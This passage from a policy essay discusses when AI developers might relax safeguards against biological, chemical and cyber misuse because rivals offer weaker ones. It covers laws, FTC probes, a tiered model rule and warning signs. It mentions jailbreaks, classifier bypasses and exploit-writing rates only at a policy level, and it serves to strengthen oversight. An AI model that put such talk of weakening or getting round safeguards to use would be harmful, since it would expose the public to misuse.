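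The act is stricter about promises that are still in force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is small next to a safeguard that costs $50 million a year, unless a court finds many separate violations. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A safety researcher who thought managers had broken the framework to match a rival could report it with this protection.

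OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, so these penalties apply to it and not to the document that contains the clause on rivals. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgment.

SB 53 also preserves duties under other laws, so a company that obeyed it could still lose a negligence case.

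### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. The version legislators first passed would have banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a developer might have argued that a risk was not unreasonable if rivals' models already posed it. The final law relies mainly on disclosure and does not appear to let a developer subtract the risk that competitors create.

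The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they may not go ahead with a model that fails them. They have considerable discretion, including over how they estimate what attackers would do without their model.

The code allows one kind of comparison with other models. A company can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model generally has to have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company also needs detailed knowledge of it. A rival's model without safeguards would rarely qualify, so the rule mainly helps companies that match a safe model.

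### Government action in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as an October analysis in Lawfare recounted. Fable 5 was suspended over a jailbreak.

The security leaders who protested made a point similar to the argument for relaxing safeguards, since it relied on what people could still get from GLM-5.2. But the models became available again with a classifier that blocked the jailbreak, which suggests that officials cared most about whether Anthropic's own safeguards worked, though it is unknown how much weight they gave to rivals' models. A company that had deliberately weakened its safeguards would have been in a worse position than one whose safeguards had failed.

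The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also begun looking at safeguards. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, was then the first to report formal demands to both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand was more than 50 pages and covered safeguarding practices, marketing materials and security incidents.

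The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its public share offering. Anthropic said the agency's AI safety investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC's interest in both safeguards and marketing matters because the agency can act against deceptive practices. A company that advertised its biological classifiers after quietly switching them off could not defend the advertisement by showing that its rivals had none. The agency can also act against unfair practices, but it must then weigh the injury to consumers against benefits to consumers or competition, which might make it easier for a company to cite its rivals in its defense. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC does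 not appear to have accused either company of relaxing a safeguard to match a competitor.

### What is known about reputation

Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. One of the studies, by Karpoff and Lott (1993), concerned corporate fraud, whose victims are often customers or investors who can take their business elsewhere. By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when companies broke environmental rules, their share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, with little sign of an additional loss of reputation.

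A misuse attack may affect a company's reputation more like pollution than like fraud. Most of the people it hurts have no dealings with the company, so customers who care mainly about price and quality might not leave. But an attack that killed thousands of people would get far more attention than an ordinary environmental violation.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is the best recent case to study. By November 24, the Center for AI Safety had counted more than 1,000 signatures on its statement against the company. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. These signatures are good evidence that Anthropic's standing had suffered among people who follow the subject closely.

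The statement is weak evidence of commercial damage, because it came nine months after the policy change and objected to the race toward self-improving AI rather than to weaker misuse safeguards. No public data appears to link the change to lost customers, resignations or lower investment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by October, so the change had evidently not ended investors' interest. It is unknown whether they would have offered more without the change.

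Anthropic paused new releases twelve days after the statement. The criticism may have contributed, but so may the FTC's investigation or problems with the filters, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice. Once a few of them explained this to the companies they had turned down, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

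Amodei is well placed to know why people join Anthropic, but he gives no figures, and his account makes the company look good. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think it will help them get the job. Anthropic could test the claim by comparing how many candidates accepted its offers before and after the February change, and by asking those who declined why they did.

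### Rivals that have paid little

Companies with weaker safeguards have so far faced few consequences for them. American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models despite their weak safeguards, and demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 quickly exceeded the company's computing capacity. In May 2026, former OpenAI employees warned that xAI's poor safety record could complicate a public offering by SpaceX, its parent company, according to a Wired article that Ramakrishnan cites.

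Liability law may favor the less careful companies. The developer of a hosted model can keep logs that help victims prove which model an attacker used, but nobody keeps such logs for private copies of an open-weight model. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can therefore give developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Victims may also find it hard to sue a foreign developer in an American court, and would find it much easier to sue a large American company with detailed records and published promises.

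Rivals have suffered little so far, but this may be due more to luck than to public indifference. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a catastrophe to an unguarded model, so customers, courts and investors have had little to react to. That can change quickly once families connect particular deaths to a product. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a group of lawsuits over harm to teenagers in January 2026 and announced its bankruptcy in October, Futurism reported, though it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Those families knew which chatbot the teenagers had used, but victims of a biological attack might never find out which model the attacker had used.

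## Deciding which safeguards may be relaxed and writing the rule

A company that wants a rule about rivals should decide which safeguards it covers before a rival forces the question. Five tests help to sort them:

1. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it? OpenAI tracks a danger only if people would feel the harm immediately or would have no feasible way to remedy it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that irreversible harms remove the chance to learn from accidents, which is how older industries became safer.
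2. How readily would blocked attackers switch to the rival's model?
3. What does the safeguard cost once the company has made its classifier precise and offered trusted access?
4. Can anyone verify what the rival's model does and how well the rival protects it?
5. How far can potential victims defend themselves? *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the useful question is whether AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, and how, rather than which side is ahead.

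The severity and self-defense tests depend mostly on the danger itself, so their results change slowly, while a single release can change the results of the switching, cost and verification tests. A company can therefore use the first two to decide whether a safeguard is core or relaxable, and the other three to decide whether it may lower a relaxable safeguard at a given time. If it averaged all five, a high commercial cost could offset the danger of a pandemic.

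### How the domains differ

| Test | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Finding and fixing software flaws | Working exploits and complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can spread worldwide | Depends on the amount released | People can usually repair the damage | From theft to the loss of vital services |
| Switching | Easy for some scientists, unknown for beginners | Unknown | Easy | Easy if the rival's model is good enough |
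| Cost of the safeguard | High for biologists | Probably low | High for defenders | Mostly falls on security testers |
| Verification | Little public evidence | Almost no public evidence | Good for open-weight models | Good, if the tests are hard enough |
| Self-defense | Slow | Partial | Good where owners patch quickly | Poor for old or critical systems |
| Tier | Core | Core | Relaxable | Core |

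An engineered virus can infect people far from where someone released it, and a company cannot stop an outbreak by switching its classifier back on. OpenAI sees "few available societal safeguards" against the worst novel agents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology because a pathogen multiplies while researchers work on a cure. It recommends spreading technology that favors defenders and restricting catastrophic technology that favors attackers.

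*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. The need for a laboratory makes any one dangerous answer less likely to lead to a biological attack. But people who already have a laboratory may lack only the knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and laboratories when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, but it apparently made nobody ill. It had used a strain meant for vaccinating animals, a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser might have noticed.

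Chemical agents do not multiply, so an attacker who wants to hurt ten times as many people generally needs much more material. Aum Shinrikyo employed trained chemists and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin, but its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than the thousands of deaths that OpenAI counts as severe harm. International controls on precursor chemicals have since made such a plant harder to supply. Even so, chemicals can kill on a much larger scale, as they did in 1984 when a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

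On severity alone, then, the case for treating chemical safeguards as core is weaker than for biological ones. A better reason to treat them as core is that a company would gain little by relaxing them. Few legitimate customers need help making nerve agents, and a company that blocks too much ordinary chemistry can correct its classifier. A second reason is that verification is poor. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for chemistry too, and a company that did the same could not confirm that a rival's model gives equal help with chemical weapons.

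### Why cyber safeguards need a finer division

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often want the same help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) divides vulnerability research into finding a flaw, proving it is real, writing a fix and checking the fix. Writing fixes mainly helps defenders, but the other three tasks can help either side.

The best evidence about defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American participants with Chinese companies that could not use the model. The participants more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and showed no sign of fixing reported flaws more slowly when compared with other vendors. Before the launch, attackers exploited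 about 1.4 percent of the participants' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies.

The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell largely because the companies disclosed more. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic chose the participants, which were much larger than the Chinese companies. Most importantly for a rule about rivals, attackers did not have the model, so Mosk's results support trusted access for defenders much more than they support giving everyone the same abilities.

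Whether wider access would help depends on how quickly people fix the flaws that models find. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But in a sample of flaws reported privately to vendors, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws sent to them in bulk, while programs that selected their reports carefully got 58 to 94 percent fixed. The programs differed in other ways too, so careful selection may not explain the whole gap.

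*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this problem as a queue and concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough to defend an organization. If a team receives 100 reports a month and can fix 60 flaws, its backlog grows by 40 a month. If a better model doubles the number of reports and the team still fixes only 60, the backlog grows by 140 a month.

Attackers can exploit flaws faster than organizations patch them. The US government lists exploited flaws a median of two to five days after their publication, according to Lbath and colleagues, while a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of an organization's machines. That gap makes a working exploit more dangerous than a list of flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that Google tracked 90 previously unknown flaws exploited in 2025, but argues that known flaws and slow patching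 remain central to attacks on businesses. Attackers don't need a model to find a known flaw, but they may need one to turn it into a working attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, where one overlooked flaw can be enough. A power company that can't easily shut down its control systems to patch them gains little from a public model that finds their weaknesses. This supports treating safeguards against exploits and complete attacks as core, and those on finding and fixing flaws as relaxable. The line is imperfect, because someone who has found a flaw has already done part of the work of exploiting it.

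### Three places to draw the line

The simplest policy makes every safeguard against catastrophic misuse core. Its supporters can argue that companies will sometimes get a review wrong, usually in the direction that earns them money. In the earlier example, one relaxation added 280 expected deaths a year. If a company wrongly approved such a relaxation in one review out of ten, and its other reviews did no harm, the average review would add 28 expected deaths a year. A fixed rule prevents those mistakes and is easy for outsiders to check. Trusted access can recover much of the legitimate work the rule blocks.

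This policy is hardest to defend in cybersecurity. Lbath and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 developed complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. If a company still stopped ordinary programmers from using a model of that generation to search their own code, the restriction would provide little protection. The company might eventually abandon the whole policy because one part had come to look absurd.

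At the other extreme, a company could treat no safeguard as core and judge every case on marginal risk. OpenAI's clause comes close to this, since it covers all the areas the company tracks. The argument for this approach is that a label such as "biological" is a poor guide to danger. A biology filter on an old model may protect nobody, while a cyber safeguard on GPT-6 Astra may prevent a disaster. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this reasoning to open models and recommends lighter measures for those well below the frontier.

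Judging every case separately would be the best policy for a company that knew all the relevant numbers. But nobody has measured the substitution rate, and the company would often be estimating it while losing customers. If it wrongly relaxes safeguards on searching for software flaws, most victims can probably recover, but nobody could reverse the same mistake in biology.

A mixed policy keeps biological and chemical safeguards core and makes some cyber safeguards relaxable. If the company relaxes a safeguard it should have kept, the mistake will be in cyber, where people can usually repair the damage and outside testers can best compare models. Critics can fairly object that the policy will sometimes keep a biological safeguard that protects nobody. If open-weight models clearly match an old model in biology, the company could propose a public amendment to its policy that lowers the minimum.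 This would be slower and more visible than using an exception.

People will also try to get around the boundary. For example, a sales team that cannot get an exception for exploits may relabel them as vulnerability research. Even so, the mixed policy best fits the differences between the domains, as long as the part that may be relaxed stays small.

### A model rule

A company that adopted the mixed policy could write the following rule. The periods are suggestions.

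1. Whatever rivals do, the company keeps its safeguards against biological weapons, chemical weapons, working exploits and complete cyberattacks at least as strong as outside testers found them on a fixed date. It also keeps monitoring accounts.
2. The company may review any other cyber safeguard only after an outside body finds that a named version of a rival's model gives attackers the same help as a named version of its own, with weaker protection.
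3. An open-weight rival counts once its weights are public. A hosted rival counts only if its model is still poorly protected 90 days after the company has warned the rival and government testers.
4. The company estimates the harm the relaxation would add, and adds the harm from all its earlier relaxations since the fixed date and from any that rivals made in response to them. The total must stay below a published limit.
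5. The head of safety, a board committee without executives and an outside assessor must all approve.
6. The company publishes its decision and reasons at least 14 days before the change.
7. The relaxation ends after six months, or sooner if the company replaces or substantially changes the model.
8. The company restores the safeguard within 24 hours if the grounds for relaxing it no longer hold or if monitoring finds serious misuse.

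The minimum in the first clause is an absolute level so that it cannot fall when the weakest rival's safeguards do. Defining the minimum by test results lets engineers replace a classifier with a better one. Monitoring belongs in the minimum because the company needs it to find out if a relaxation has gone wrong.

A rival's description of its own model should not be enough to start a review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' frameworks define risk tiers differently, so two models rated dangerous by their developers may not be comparable. A lost contract should not start a review either, although the sales team may pass on evidence about a rival. Comparing safeguards may become easier because OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks.

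When estimating added harm, the company should assume that no more than half of blocked attackers would switch to a rival, unless someone has measured a higher rate. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, with an equally good rival, relaxing the safeguard would then add 0.26 successful attacks a year. This assumption puts the burden of proof on the company that wants the change.

### Whether open-weight models should count

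If the rule counts open-weight models as rivals, every safeguard that may be relaxed becomes temporary. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models match closed models' benchmark scores after about eight months, and AISI estimates a shorter lag for cybersecurity. Defenders may need more time than that. If a flaw takes three or four months to fix and the patch takes another six to reach most machines, attackers can use the flaw for nine or ten months.

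But open-weight models are permanent and the easiest to test, so it would be odd to leave them out. A sensible compromise is to count them only for relaxable safeguards, and only against a company model that they match. The nine or ten months are another reason to keep functional exploits in the core tier.

A hosted rival's safeguards may be weak only briefly. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and waiting that long before relaxing safeguards would give the rival a chance to repair its own. A rival that weakened its safeguards to match the company should not count as a reason to relax them further, because otherwise the two companies could keep lowering theirs in response to each other.

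### Approval, notice and the return of the safeguard

Under OpenAI's framework, senior management can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. The model rule instead gives a veto to people who have no stake in sales. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers are a good starting point, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and advise against organizations whose income comes entirely from AI developers.

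Suitable assessors are also becoming easier to find. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who work inside a company could also notice if it changed a safeguard without announcing it.

The public notice should name the models, the estimated added harm and the total so far, because outsiders can't dispute an announcement without specifics. It should not list the requests that will now succeed, because that would help attackers. Two weeks gives a government tester enough time to raise an objection, though not to repeat all the work.

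Six months is long enough for a relaxation to last, since GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol in less time than that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after a material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. The same changes should end a relaxation early. To renew a relaxation, the company should have to make its case again with new evidence, or the relaxation will become permanent by habit.

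While a safeguard is relaxed, the company should keep the old classifier running, which now takes little compute, and record what it would have blocked. Staff can then see what the relaxation lets through and restore the block quickly. The 24-hour limit looks realistic for a large developer, since OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes when monitoring finds worrying activity in its own research systems.

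### A rival drops its biological classifiers

Suppose a rival with an equally capable hosted model switches off its biological classifiers. Within a month, several university laboratories have moved to the rival, and the company's sales director asks for the same change. The model rule forbids this because biological classifiers are core safeguards. The company doesn't have to estimate how many attackers would switch to the rival, which it could not settle with the evidence it has.

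The company should still warn both the rival and government testers, and find out why the laboratories left. If its classifier was blocking harmless protein research, correcting it could win some of them back, and faster trusted access could help those that study viruses. The company might even need stronger safeguards, since an attacker can now use the rival's model for some steps and the company's for the rest.

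Keeping the classifier would be harder to defend if the rival had published its weights and outside tests had found the two models equal, because the company's classifier might then protect almost nobody. OpenAI's clause could permit a relaxation in that case. A company that follows the model rule accepts the loss to research because tests can miss a difference between two models, and the company could never take back the extra help it had given.

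### A rival offers unrestricted vulnerability discovery

Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that will search any code for flaws and write exploits for them. The company sells an older model that is about as capable as the rival's and a new one that is much better, and it restricts vulnerability searches on both. It can consider relaxing only the restriction on searches, because the safeguard against writing working exploits remains core even though the rival's model provides them.

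Outside testers then have to compare the models, and one figure is not enough for that. Lbath and colleagues report that when a published system used DeepSeek V4 Pro to search a production codebase, 94.5 percent of the flaws it reported were real. This figure does not measure how many flaws the system missed, so another model could match it while finding ten times as many real flaws.

In this invented calculation, the relaxation would let 200 more attackers a year search for flaws with either model. Half of them would otherwise have switched to the rival. Each successful attack does $200,000 of damage.

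| | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the company's model | 3% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the rival's model | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Chance of success with neither | 1% | 1% |
| Successful attacks added per year | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| Damage added per year | $440,000 | $3.24 million |

If the published limit were $1 million, the company could relax the safeguard on the older model but not on the new one. Vetted defenders could still use the new model to search for flaws through trusted access. The company should also look for rare disasters that don't show up in the average, such as an attack on software that many hospitals use.

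A relaxation will help defenders more if they can fix what they find. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed only 165 (5 percent) of the 3,216 flaws Anthropic had reported to them directly, according to Lbath and colleagues. They had fixed 25 percent of those a security firm had reviewed first. The company could therefore have its model draft a patch for each flaw and tell users to check their findings before reporting them.

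The company might not need to mention the rival. If vulnerability searches help defenders more than attackers, that is a reason to allow them even when no competitor does. Anthropic opened such searches to users of Fable 5.1, apparently without relying on any clause about rivals. A company that allows searches because they help defenders should say so publicly, so that outsiders can ask for evidence that defenders have benefited.

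### Signs that the rule is failing

A rule can look strict on paper while the company uses it to approve whatever its sales staff want. Several patterns would suggest that this is happening:

- The company uses the rule repeatedly. Several relaxations in a year suggest that it has become a routine way to make product decisions.
- Reviews follow commercial losses. An assessor can check this by comparing the date of each review with the dates on which large customers left.
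- The baseline keeps changing. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier years, their own previous models and competitors' models. A company that switches among these from one review to the next can usually find one that favors relaxing.
- Safeguards change without a notice. The gap in Anthropic's filtering of its contractors' traffic shows how long a lapse can last. An assessor could send the same test requests every month and compare the results with the published notices.
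- Nobody ever refuses. If the approvers accept every proposal and renew every relaxation, their approval provides little protection.
- The permitted category grows. "Finding flaws" might first include a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, then a working exploit.

Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers check, roughly once a year, whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. A company with a rule like this one could have the same reviewers look for these patterns. A single sign may have an innocent explanation, such as several rivals releasing strong models in the same month. If two appear within a year, the board should suspend the rule, restore the safeguards and ask someone who took no part in the earlier reviews to examine those reviews.
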